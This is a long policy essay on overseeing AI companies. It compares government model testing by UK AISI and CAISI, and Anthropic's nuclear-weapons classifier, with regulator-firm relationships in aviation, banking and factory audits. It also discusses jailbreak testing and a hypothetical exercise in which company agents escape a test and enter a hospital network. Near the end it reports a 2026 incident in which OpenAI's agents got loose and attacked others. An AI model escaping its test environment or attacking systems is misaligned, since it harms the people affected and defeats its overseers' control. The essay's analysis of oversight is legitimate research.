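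The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons, flagged none of the harmless ones, and was right 96.2% of the time overall. All its errors were missed weapons prompts, so nearly three-quarters of the test prompts must have been about weapons. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. If the total was close to 300, about 80 prompts were harmless.

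Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless prompts would still make no mistakes on 80 of them about one time in twenty. In ordinary use, harmless conversations about nuclear topics presumably far outnumber dangerous ones, so false alarms at that rate would greatly outnumber the real cases. The test also may not have been fully independent. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic used the synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it kept some back for the final score.

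Anthropic then ran the classifier on some of Claude's real traffic. It caught deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members didn't know it was running. It also flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East, which had put nuclear weapons in the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as discussions of current events. The written signs evidently left out some of what a person who follows the news would have understood.

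Codification clearly worked in this case. The knowledge of a few officials now helps to screen conversations they will never read. Much of the original difficulty was secrecy, which the officials overcame by writing down a version of what they knew that they were allowed to share. When a rule was hard to state, they could still say whether the classifier had judged an example correctly, and so pass on their judgement without fully explaining it.

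Getting that far took a working relationship. Anthropic says the hardest part was getting a national security agency and a private company to cooperate, not the technology. The company planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. Those classifiers should take less time than the first, which took a year, because the method is now written down. But each developer will still need someone at the NNSA to show it the list and check its examples.

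## Trust between regulator and firm in aviation and banking

American aviation and bank regulators have worked closely for decades with companies they can also fine or shut down. Some of these relationships taught officials things they could hardly have learned otherwise. Others ended in deaths or bank failures, and investigators then published what officials had known and what they had missed. AI testing doesn't yet have a record like this.

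### What an airline gets for admitting a violation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has about 4,000 safety inspectors, far too few to watch every flight and repair, so since the late 1990s it has offered leniency to airlines and airline employees who report their own mistakes.

An airline that discovers it has missed a required inspection of its rudders can report this under the FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024). It must tell the agency within 24 hours, and normally before the agency finds out some other way. The violation must not have been intentional or reckless, and it must not cast doubt on whether the airline is fit to operate. The airline must also stop the violation at once and propose a lasting fix, which it later audits.

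If the FAA accepts the report, it takes no action against the airline, but it can still use what it has learned to decide where to inspect next. If it rejects the report, it investigates and may use everything in the report as evidence. Either way, the law protects the report from public release.

Pilots, mechanics and other employees have a separate scheme, the Aviation Safety Action Program. A committee with one member each from the airline, the union (if there is one) and the FAA reads every report and tries to agree on what to do. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) excludes reports that involve crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification. If the members can't agree about an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides whether to accept the report. The airline may reject the committee's advice on a wider problem, but it must record its reasons.

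The employee scheme grew to more than 200 local programmes and, by one estimate from 2012, over 60,000 reports a year. "The program lives and dies on confidentiality," says an airline manager quoted in Mills, Koliba and Reiss (2018), *Ensuring Compliance From 35,000 Feet*. Airlines and unions were so worried about handing reports to FAA headquarters that the agency had a contractor, MITRE, put servers at each airline. MITRE searches the reports there and gives the FAA combined results without the airlines' names. This arrangement is similar to the sealed computer that UK AISI tried with Anthropic, but older and simpler.

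### Learning the programmes weren't designed to produce

Mills and Reiss (2014), in *Secondary learning and the unintended benefits of collaborative mechanisms*, found that the two programmes taught people a good deal beyond the violations themselves. They called this secondary learning. It covers how the industry usually works, who does which job, which problems are typical and how people handle them. Outsiders and managers who spend little time where the work is done rarely see these details.

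Ramaprakash's *Critical Review of Peer Reviewed Journal* (2022), a contract pilot's review of the study, gives some examples. Airline managers discovered through the employee scheme that their safety messages weren't getting through, because few pilots checked their company email. FAA officials negotiating a repair with an airline heard which solutions it thought feasible and why it rejected the others. They also got a sense of how seriously its senior managers took safety.

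The solutions an airline rejects are probably the best example, for AI testing, of what an inspector can learn beyond the written disclosure. One airline's compliance director told the researchers that his company would not replace a computer system just to cure a quirk, although it could. A written disclosure has to describe the fix that the airline chose. An inspector who was present for the discussions also knows what the airline wasn't willing to pay for, and can ask about it next time. Much of this could be written down, but nobody would have known to include it on the form.

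The study supports the view that relationships matter, but it is small. Mills and colleagues report 13 interviews and two committee meetings in 2009 and 2010. Most of the people interviewed helped to run the programmes, so they had reason to think well of them. The local relationships ranged from very friendly to adversarial, which strengthens the evidence, but nobody measured how much the FAA learned or whether flying became safer as a result.

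A later audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Further Actions Are Needed To Improve FAA’s Oversight* (2014), concluded that the FAA didn't know the root causes of the violations airlines were reporting, partly because it didn't require airlines to identify or document them. The auditors had visited ten airlines and interviewed 53 inspectors. An inspector could evidently learn a lot about an airline's habits from these conversations without learning why it had missed a particular inspection. The FAA's *Interim Guidance for Accepting a Voluntary Self-Disclosure* (2026), which lets airlines handle disclosures through their own safety systems, now requires inspectors to record the rule broken, the root cause and the correction.

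### When the inspector's supervisor was a friend

The worst known abuse of the company programme involved Southwest Airlines. Mills and colleagues tell the story from congressional and inspector general's records.

Starting in 2003, FAA inspector Charalambe Boutris found that Southwest's maintenance records didn't meet legal requirements. He repeatedly asked his supervisor to open a formal investigation, but the supervisor refused. On 15 March 2007, Southwest told the supervisor that 47 of its aircraft had flown past the deadline for a required crack inspection, and it filed a voluntary disclosure four days later.

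To qualify for leniency, Southwest had to have stopped flying the aircraft. The supervisor confirmed that it had, but the planes kept carrying passengers until 23 March, and six had cracks up to four inches long. Southwest's regulatory compliance manager was the supervisor's friend and had once worked for him at the FAA. Investigators also learned from phone records that FAA inspectors had sometimes warned the airline which inspections were coming, so that it could disclose a violation before they "found" it.

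This was an excellent channel, but the useful information was going from the regulator to the airline.

Boutris took his evidence to a federal office for whistleblowers and to Congress, which held a hearing in April 2008. The FAA ordered checks on other airlines. American Airlines grounded all its MD-80s and cancelled 3,100 flights in four days, so Southwest's overly close relationship with its regulator also disrupted travel for another airline's passengers.

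Mills and colleagues think a union representative would probably have prevented the abuse, since the employee scheme has one and the company scheme doesn't. That's plausible, and close to Ayres and Braithwaite's idea of a third party who watches the regulator. But the committees have had problems too. The DOT Office of Inspector General audited the employee scheme after an FAA inspector complained that the scheme had accepted a report about a fatal accident (*FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits*, 2009).

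The rules are tighter now. A senior manager has to agree before an inspector can accept or close a company's disclosure, and under a 2012 law the FAA must check whether the same root cause has come up before. Former inspectors must also wait two years before they can deal with the agency on behalf of an airline they used to oversee.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can fly passengers in it. It has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check parts of the design on its behalf. In the older system these employees dealt directly with FAA engineers. Under the arrangement Boeing adopted in 2009, Boeing selected them and they reported to Boeing managers, who dealt with the FAA.

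The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push it back down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could repeatedly force the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up.

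Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the tail about 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this, but the agency's inspector general found in 2020 that key certification engineers and the people deciding how much training pilots needed did not. So part of the failure was within the FAA, where information that one group had did not reach others who needed it.

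The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed the following March, killing 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). A faulty sensor reading set off MCAS in both crashes.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) is the main account of what the FAA didn't learn. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing still assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test but didn't tell the agency.

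The committee called this problem "conflicted representation" and listed it as one of five main factors, along with production pressure, faulty assumptions about the design, a culture of concealment and Boeing's influence over the FAA. Boeing withheld crucial information from the agency and hid the existence of MCAS from pilots, according to the findings quoted in Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. FAA managers also overruled their own specialists at Boeing's request. In *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, Levin (2020) summarised the causes as failures by Boeing's engineers, deception by the company and significant errors by the government.

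The committee's Republicans called the report partisan. But the Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, ran its own investigation and heard similar complaints from 57 whistleblowers, including that FAA managers favoured the companies and undermined front-line inspectors.

The FAA's managers were probably too close to Boeing, but its engineers seem to have been too distant. They depended on what Boeing's managers passed on to them and had lost much of their direct contact with the people who understood the software. More socializing with Boeing's executives would have made things worse, while more technical meetings, however awkward, might well have helped.

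In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve each employee whom a large manufacturer picks to act on the agency's behalf. The law also bars companies from interfering with that work and requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

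These changes didn't settle how close the agency should be to the companies it regulates. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it. That June, the FAA's head, Mike Whitaker, told senators the agency had been "too hands-off", with too many paperwork audits and too few inspections. The agency put more inspectors in Boeing's factories. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing do some of the final safety checks on new aircraft again, after doing them all itself for several years.

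### Examiners who work inside the bank

Bank supervisors in the United States have more contact with banks than the FAA has with most companies. The largest banks have long had teams of government examiners working in their offices for most of the year. The examiners can demand almost any record and can order a bank to change its practices or restrict its business.

Bank examiners' findings are confidential. Examination reports and ratings belong to the regulator, and a bank that publishes its own rating without permission breaks the law. The usual justification is that news of a weakness could start a run on the bank, and that bankers are franker when they know their answers won't be made public.

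The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had examiners in many of the biggest banks before the 2008 financial crisis, but they failed to see it coming. The New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why. Dudley gave him unlimited access, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014).

Beim reported in 2009 that supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York deferred too much to the banks they oversaw, so they looked for problems less aggressively and didn't follow up forcefully on those they found. Staff were afraid of contradicting their superiors, and concerns tended to be softened as they passed through layers of people who wanted consensus. One person he interviewed said they had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim wanted the New York Fed to recruit and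 protect people who would speak up.

His evidence came mostly from interviews, and people explaining a disaster after the fact may exaggerate how clearly they saw it at the time. But they were criticising their own employer in a document meant to be internal. It became public only when the official inquiry into the crisis released it in 2011.

Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded meetings at the New York Fed in 2011 and 2012. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this and said it had fired her for poor performance. A court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right.

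The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 showed a weakness of written findings as well. The Federal Reserve's review, published that April, found that supervisors had identified many of the bank's problems but hadn't made it fix them fast enough. When the bank collapsed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. All of them were in writing, but depositors and other outsiders couldn't see them, though publishing them might have caused the run sooner.

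Unlike the FAA with MCAS, the bank examiners often had the information, or enough of it to be worried, but didn't press the point.

### How the AI agreements compare

The table scores each relationship on five features. A feature is strong if it helps officials judge independently of the company and act on that judgement. The scores are rough, and the Boeing column describes the period before the crashes.

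| Feature | Airline disclosures | 737 MAX certification | Large US banks | AI testing by UK AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power behind the talk | Strong: fines, loss of certificate | Strong: no sales without approval | Strong: orders and limits on business | Weak: access is voluntary |
| Technical knowledge outside the company | Mixed: inspectors know aircraft, airlines know their own operations | Weak: Boeing understood MCAS far better | Mixed: full access to records, complex trading | Mixed: companies know the model, officials know weapons and attacks |
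| Rotation of staff | Mixed: limits on former inspectors | Weak: Boeing's own employees did much of the checking | Mixed: lead examiners usually move within about five years | Weak: people leave often, but not by plan |
| Outside review | Mixed: auditors, Congress and, in one scheme, unions | Weak until the crashes | Mixed: auditors and Congress, often after a failure | Weak: private agreements, no regular reviewer of findings |
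| Publication | Weak | Weak | Weak | Mixed: regular in Britain, restricted in the US |

All three older regulators had plenty of legal power, so that power doesn't explain why some cases went well and others badly. Without it, however, airlines would have little reason to disclose anything. In *Lessons learned from collaboration at FAA*, Russell Mills told the Federal News Network that airlines value leniency because they could otherwise be fined. The threat of a fine can also backfire. Southwest's potential fine grew with each flight by an uninspected aircraft, and Mills and colleagues suggest that this made honest disclosure less attractive.

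Aviation and banking don't clearly differ in how much they publish, either. The airline programmes that Mills and Reiss praised are about as secret as the rating a regulator gives a bank, and they might not survive if they were made public. Publishing more may therefore not always be the remedy when a regulator and a firm are too close.

Outside review looks more important. Boutris could go over his supervisor's head to people with no friends at Southwest, and that ended the abuse. At Boeing and the New York Fed, serious outside scrutiny came only after the damage. Rotation is harder to judge from cases like these, and studies of inspectors give better evidence. Four cases can't prove any of this, especially since the disasters were selected for being disasters. If a close relationship prevented a crash, there would have been no congressional hearing to document it.

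The AI agreements are weakest on outside checks, which the Southwest case suggests matter most. An official at UK AISI or CAISI who thought a colleague had softened a finding could complain to a legislator, but nobody outside would have been checking routinely. The agreements do better on technical knowledge than the 737 MAX arrangement did. CAISI found a working attack on ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI hadn't known about, whereas the FAA relied on Boeing to tell it how the software behaved.

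UK AISI and CAISI can't offer AI companies the bargain that the FAA offers airlines. When an airline reports that it broke a rule, the FAA waives the fine. A company that tells CAISI about a weak safeguard usually hasn't broken any rule that CAISI enforces, so there is no fine to waive. CAISI has to offer expertise instead, which becomes less useful to a company as its own red team improves.

Aviation also has thousands of similar flights a day, so the FAA can count reports, look for trends and see whether a fix worked. AI testers see only a handful of new models a year, from a handful of companies, and the next model may fail in a new way. Because AI testers have less data, their feel for a company's habits may be more useful than an aviation inspector's, but it is also harder to check.

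Under the FAA's 2026 guidance, inspectors must have access to the parts of an airline's safety system that they need to check a disclosure, and FAA employees "will not be subject to a nondisclosure agreement". The law protects the airline's information instead. AI testers usually sign such agreements with the company, which gives the company a say in what they may later repeat. This difference would be fairly easy to change. A statute that protected model secrets in the same way would let governments promise confidentiality without negotiating it with each company.

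## What studies measure about familiar and independent inspectors

Some researchers have studied thousands of ordinary inspections, most of which never led to a scandal, and others have run experiments on who does the inspecting. Their results give a better idea of how much closeness usually matters than the investigations of Southwest, Boeing and the New York Fed do.

"Closeness" in this research can mean that an inspector knows the site, likes the people there or depends on them for income. Suppose an inspector has visited the same toy factory every year for five years. She knows that workers stack boxes in front of the back exit in the busy season, and she has come to like the manager. The factory also pays her fee and could hire someone else next year. Knowing the site should help her find the boxes, but liking the manager or wanting the fee might tempt her to leave them out of her report.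 These kinds of closeness don't have to occur together. A government inspector can know a factory well without liking its manager, and earn the same salary whatever she reports.

### Auditors whom the plants paid

The best evidence about pay comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The state's pollution regulator oversees about 20,000 plants. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures what comes out of the chimneys and drains, and reports to the plant and the regulator.

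The scheme's safeguards limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant and let the regulator withdraw a dishonest firm's certificate. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements. In a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016), an official recalls having a "gut feeling" about some of the auditors, "but we had no proof". The suspicion was correct, but the regulator couldn't do much about it until somebody measured the problem.

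The researchers and the regulator picked 233 of 473 plants at random and changed the rules for them. Each of these plants had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges made surprise visits to repeat a fifth of the measurements, typically about ten days later. In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed best with the repeats earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

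Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke. When the colleges repeated the measurements, 59% of the readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80%.

The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the heaviest penalties if auditors reported honestly. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, the regulator issued a closure warning or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so in less than 10% of cases. More honest testing of AI models might have less effect on companies, because UK AISI and CAISI have no comparable penalties.

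Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at plants under the new rules. This result counts against the idea that auditors who are deeply involved with a client can't be impartial, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to the psychologist Max Bazerman and others. A firm that reports accurately at one plant and falsely at another evidently knows how to audit accurately. Friendship could still have played some part, since the plants under the old rules had chosen their auditors and might have known them for years.

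The experiment's main limit is that it changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the effect came from the random assignment, the central fund, the repeat measurements or the bonus. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, and late in the experiment, auditors became more accurate at old-rule plants if one of their clients had recently had a surprise visit. Both results suggest that checking an auditor's work matters in its own right. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that in time the colleges might start colluding with the auditors.

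Rotation alone had not been enough. Gujarat's three-year limit was already in force when auditors were falsifying more than a quarter of their readings. A new auditor whom the plant chooses and pays has much the same reason to please it as the old one did.

Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of a credit-rating agency where a surveillance team judged bundles of debt more accurately than the team with business responsibilities did. This result gives some support for letting one group of AI testers work with a company while another group in the same organization decides how serious the findings are.

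### Auditors who come back

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) looks at pay and familiarity separately. It uses records from one of the world's largest firms that audit factories for brands, covering 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009. The factories mostly made goods such as clothes, electronics and toys. The auditors looked for problems such as child labour, pay below the minimum wage and blocked exits, and found an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

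The researchers compared audits of the same factory and adjusted for the number of earlier audits, because factories fix problems and later audits usually find fewer. Teams that included someone who had been to the factory before reported 4% fewer violations than teams of newcomers. Teams also reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand buying the goods paid.

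Both effects are modest, about a quarter of a violation and half a violation per audit. They're much smaller than the change in Gujarat, where the experiment replaced nearly every incentive the auditors had. Other features of the team mattered about as much as familiarity. For example, mixed-gender teams reported 7% more violations than all-male teams. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the firm's courses reported about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two.

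Teams with more years of auditing experience also reported more violations, though with diminishing returns. Managers told the researchers that auditors learn skills on the job, such as how to tell that a factory employs children when none are there on the day. Experience of the particular factory, however, slightly lowered the number of violations reported. Even if AI testers need years of practice, it doesn't follow that they need to spend those years at the same company.

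The firm didn't assign these auditors at random, but it chose them mainly for their languages and availability, so it probably wasn't sending returning auditors to cleaner factories. Short and colleagues suggest that the count is lower because returning auditors concentrate on the kinds of problem they found last time or grow too friendly with managers, but their data can't show which. A returning auditor may also have persuaded the factory to fix more than another auditor would have, in which case the lower count reflects a real improvement.

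George Ball, a management scholar at Indiana University, made a similar objection in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study*. He argued that a count of violations can't show whether a plant is improving or its inspector is getting complacent, so he and two colleagues looked at what happened after inspections.

*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) studied US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of medical device factories. According to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), the study examined the outcomes of 4,767 inspections over seven years and device recalls. The FDA pays its own investigators, so payment by the factories can't explain the results.

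In Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017), Ball said that the result of an investigator's first visit to a plant predicted the risk of later recalls well, but that results from the same investigator's repeat visits predicted it much less well. The plants also seemed to get worse. Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?* reports that a device maker's risk of a recall was 21% higher when the same investigator inspected it a second time, and 57% higher after a third inspection.

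Ball added that this risk went up regardless of what the investigator concluded, which suggests that the trouble isn't only in the investigator's report. His co-author, Enno Siemsen, thought plants might relax their standards once they were familiar with an investigator. They may have learned what she looks at and what she skips.

The 57% figure rests on fewer cases than the 21% figure. The online appendices to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* list 1,285 second visits by the same investigator but only 171 third visits and 114 later ones. The study was also observational, so if the FDA tended to send the same person back to plants that worried it, some of the extra recalls would have happened under any investigator. The researchers estimated that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, but a trial of rotation would be better evidence than this projection.

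### Knowing where to look

Neither study of repeat visits found that knowing a site helped, but both looked only at inspectors who were already at the factory. Officials also use what they know to decide which factories to visit. In a second experiment with Gujarat's regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested how useful that knowledge was (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018).

The experiment covered 960 plants in three districts and gave half of them extra inspections. According to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, each plant in this group was guaranteed one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. The regulator's teams, each with an engineer and a scientist, had to visit the plants selected by a random draw, so the regulator could not direct the extra inspections to plants it suspected.

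The extra visits doubled the rate of inspection but improved compliance only slightly. They found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections the regulator chose itself. When the regulator was free to choose, it visited half of the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be the dirtiest ten times. The researchers used a model of the regulator's decisions to simulate other policies and estimated that the inspections it chose reduced pollution three times more than the same number of random ones would have.

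That is good evidence that officials' judgement has value, but it doesn't show that the judgement depended on unwritten knowledge. In the *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”* (2018), Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator has to document everything it does about a plant. They follow one plant's file from an inspection in September 2008, through two closure orders and the installation of some new equipment, to permission to reopen the following June. A newcomer who read that file would know to watch the plant closely. The experiment measured the benefit of using what the regulator knew, without separating what was on file from what only its staff knew.

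The regulator did better than a random draw, but its information was still poor, and Duflo and colleagues estimate that better monitoring would reduce emissions. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, a study of American workplace safety inspections, suggests how much written data can help. Inspections led to 9% fewer serious injuries and illnesses over the following five years. For the same cost, the agency could have prevented 66% more injuries at the places it inspected if it had used a machine-learning algorithm to pick the workplaces where a visit would do the most good.

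Both studies relied on inspections at randomly chosen sites, which provided the only basis of comparison for the officials' choices. An agency that inspects only the sites it suspects will keep finding problems there but learn little about the rest.

### Managers who felt trusted

The strongest case for warmer relations comes from a study of government inspections at 410 Australian nursing homes in the late 1980s. John Braithwaite, who proposed with Ian Ayres that a public-interest group should watch the regulator, worked on the study with Toni Makkai. *Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite 1994) describes how they combined the inspection results with interviews with the homes' directors to find out whether managers take advantage of inspectors who trust them or try to live up to that trust.

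Braithwaite concludes that the second happens more often. Homes complied better with standards of care after their managers believed that inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. He recommends that regulators begin with dialogue and trust, and turn to punishment if a firm abuses that trust.

The inspectors may have correctly spotted which homes were untrustworthy and at risk of slipping into poor care, and behaved more distrustfully towards them. The trusted homes would then have improved more however inspectors treated them. A fairer test would have inspectors use a trusting or a guarded manner at random, with the same checks either way.

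Managers in these homes responded to more than the inspectors' manner. Another study of 410 homes, Makkai and Braithwaite's *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (1994), found partial support for the idea that homes comply better when their chief executives think inspectors are likely to catch violations. An inspector can be courteous to managers and still be likely to catch violations.

The Australian nursing home study is about inspectors who trust managers. In AI testing, the harder problem is usually getting a company to trust the testers with its unfinished safeguards, and the study offers no direct evidence on that. It also doesn't show that inspectors and managers should be friends. An inspector can assume good faith and explain what she is doing while still recording every violation she finds.

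### How far the results apply to AI testing

There is strong evidence against letting a company choose and pay its inspector, because an experiment and a very large set of records support the same conclusion. The evidence against sending the same inspector back repeatedly is moderate. General skill and good information about where to look both seem to help. None of these studies measured how much inspectors liked the people they inspected, so the case against friendship rests on what researchers infer from repeat visits.

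The warning about pay applies most directly to the auditors whom AI companies have agreed to hire under the White House accord, while governments pay the staff of UK AISI and CAISI. But Gujarat's new rules also stopped a plant from dismissing its auditor, and an AI company can in effect dismiss a government tester by not sending its next model. Government testers have a milder form of the same problem if auditors misreported mainly because plants could replace them, but mostly avoid it if the fee itself was the cause. The experiment changed pay and dismissal at the same time, so we can't tell from it which caused the misreporting.

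The results on repeat visits are harder to apply to AI testing, because models change much faster than factories. A tester's friendship with a company's engineers can outlast several versions of a filter, so the benefits of familiarity may fade sooner than the harms. However, a new factory inspector can see a blocked exit on her first morning, while a new AI tester may need weeks to understand how a company's safeguards fit together. Until she does, she has to rely on what the company tells her, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better where an auditor must spend time learning a client's business.

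Testers could perhaps stay with a company for several models and then move. Whether that is the right remedy depends on why a returning tester might report less:

| Possible reason | Rotating testers | A separate team that judges the findings | A repeat test by another team |
|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps to the kinds of attack that worked before | Should help | Little help, since the missing flaw isn't in her notes | Should help |
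| She softens what she writes | Should help | Should help, if the team sees her raw results | Should help |
| The company has learned her methods | Helps only if the newcomer tests differently | Little help | Helps only if the other team tests differently |

The factory audits don't show that pairing a returning tester with a newcomer works as a compromise. Short and colleagues counted a team as familiar if even one member had been to the factory before, and those teams reported fewer violations on average.

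AI testing also involves far fewer cases. A rough formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that a test produces *λ* findings on average and that the number varies only by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *D* findings between familiar and new testers, a study needs about

*n* = 16*λ*/*D*²

tests in each group. With the factory auditors' average of 6.5 and a 4% difference, *D* is 0.26 and *n* is about 1,500. If familiar testers had done half of CAISI's first 40 evaluations and newcomers the other half, the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 35%. Real tests vary more than this, so even that is optimistic. UK AISI and CAISI can't expect to learn from their own records whether familiarity has a small effect on their work, though they might notice a large one.

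The most serious gap is that AI testing has no outcome measure like a recall or a pollution reading. When testers find fewer flaws in a safeguard than they did six months earlier, the safeguard may be better or the testers may be missing more. This is Ball's objection to counting violations, and it also applies to the collaborations with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institutes could count the serious jailbreaks that outsiders find after release and check which of them the government's testers had missed. But a popular model attracts more attackers, so a high count wouldn't necessarily mean the testing was poor.

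Repeat tests like those in Gujarat look more promising. They might work better for AI than for industrial plants, because a plant's emissions can change between the auditor's visit and the repeat test, while a company can keep an exact copy of the model and its safeguards. A second team with the same access could retest one model in five without seeing the first team's report.

For 40 evaluations, that would mean eight repeat tests. Suppose testers left a serious flaw out of 29% of their reports, the rate at which Gujarat's auditors misreported readings, and the second team always found what was missing. The eight tests would then have a 94% chance of exposing at least one omission. If testers left a serious flaw out of only 4% of reports, the chance would be 28%.

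## Do exercises and standing contacts help when an incident happens?

A channel between a government and a company is harder to check than a tester's findings, which a second team can check. The phone number on file may belong to someone who has left, and nobody will notice until there is an incident or an exercise. Governments and companies hold exercises partly for that reason. Several real incidents in 2026 also showed who called whom.

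### What happens in a tabletop exercise

The organisers choose a plan to test and invent an emergency that should strain it. They invite the people who would have to respond from each organisation in the plan. A facilitator describes the first event, and the participants say what they would do. The facilitator then adds complications, often skipping hours or days to reach the next hard decision. Afterwards the group discusses what went wrong, and somebody records the gaps and who will fix them.

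Suppose CAISI held an exercise with an AI company. The facilitator tells the participants that it is ten o'clock on a Saturday night and the company's agents have escaped from a test and entered a hospital's network. The company's head of security says she would call CAISI, but the number she has is for an official who has resigned. The CAISI official says he would warn the hospital, then admits that he doesn't know whom to ask for. The company's lawyer wants to read the contract before anyone makes a call. Within ten minutes, the participants have found several problems with their plan and met each other.

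*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) cites several studies in which participants found discussion and networking the most valuable part of a tabletop exercise. Organisers often intend the exercises to build relationships. *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* (Dausey, Buehler and Lurie, 2007) describes 31 exercises with American health departments, which had been holding such exercises partly for this purpose.

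An exercise produces some written results, such as a corrected phone list, that anyone can use, including a person hired the following week. But if an engineer gets a call at midnight asking her to shut down an expensive experiment, she may agree more readily if she spent an afternoon with the caller at an exercise, whereas a stranger would have to persuade her first.

Tabletop exercises, in which people talk through a scenario, are inexpensive and put little pressure on participants. Live exercises, in which people do their jobs in something close to real time, have exposed mistakes that nobody noticed in discussion.

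### The exercises CISA ran with AI companies

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American civilian networks, held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents on 13 June 2024. The four-hour exercise brought together more than 50 AI experts at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, according to CISA's press release. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the Defense Department took part, as did OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM, Palantir, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. CyberScoop reported that cyber security agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed.

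CISA described the scenario only as a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. Participants worked through how they would share information and coordinate a response. Several said afterwards that an attack on such a system would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).

A second exercise followed in September at the San Francisco headquarters of the data company Scale AI, this time with an incident in financial services. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's partnership with industry, ran both exercises. In January 2025, CISA published the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. The playbook, which is entirely voluntary, gives companies checklists of what to report about an incident or vulnerability and explains what CISA will do with the information.

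The playbook is the clearest written product of the two exercises, and someone who attended neither can follow it. The contacts are harder to trace. Jen Easterly, CISA's director at the time, left in January 2025, and neither CISA nor the companies have said how many of the people who met in Reston still had the same jobs when OpenAI's agents got loose two years later.

The scenario, an attack on an AI system, also differed from the worst incident of 2026, in which the AI system was the attacker. Some of the practice should carry over, since both kinds of incident require people to share evidence quickly. But a company under attack usually knows that it needs help, whereas OpenAI didn't know for more than a week that its own agents had attacked anyone.

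### What hospitals got out of theirs

Most of the evidence on whether exercises work comes from health services, because they hold so many. NHS England requires hospitals to test their communications every six months and to hold a tabletop exercise every year and a live one every three years.

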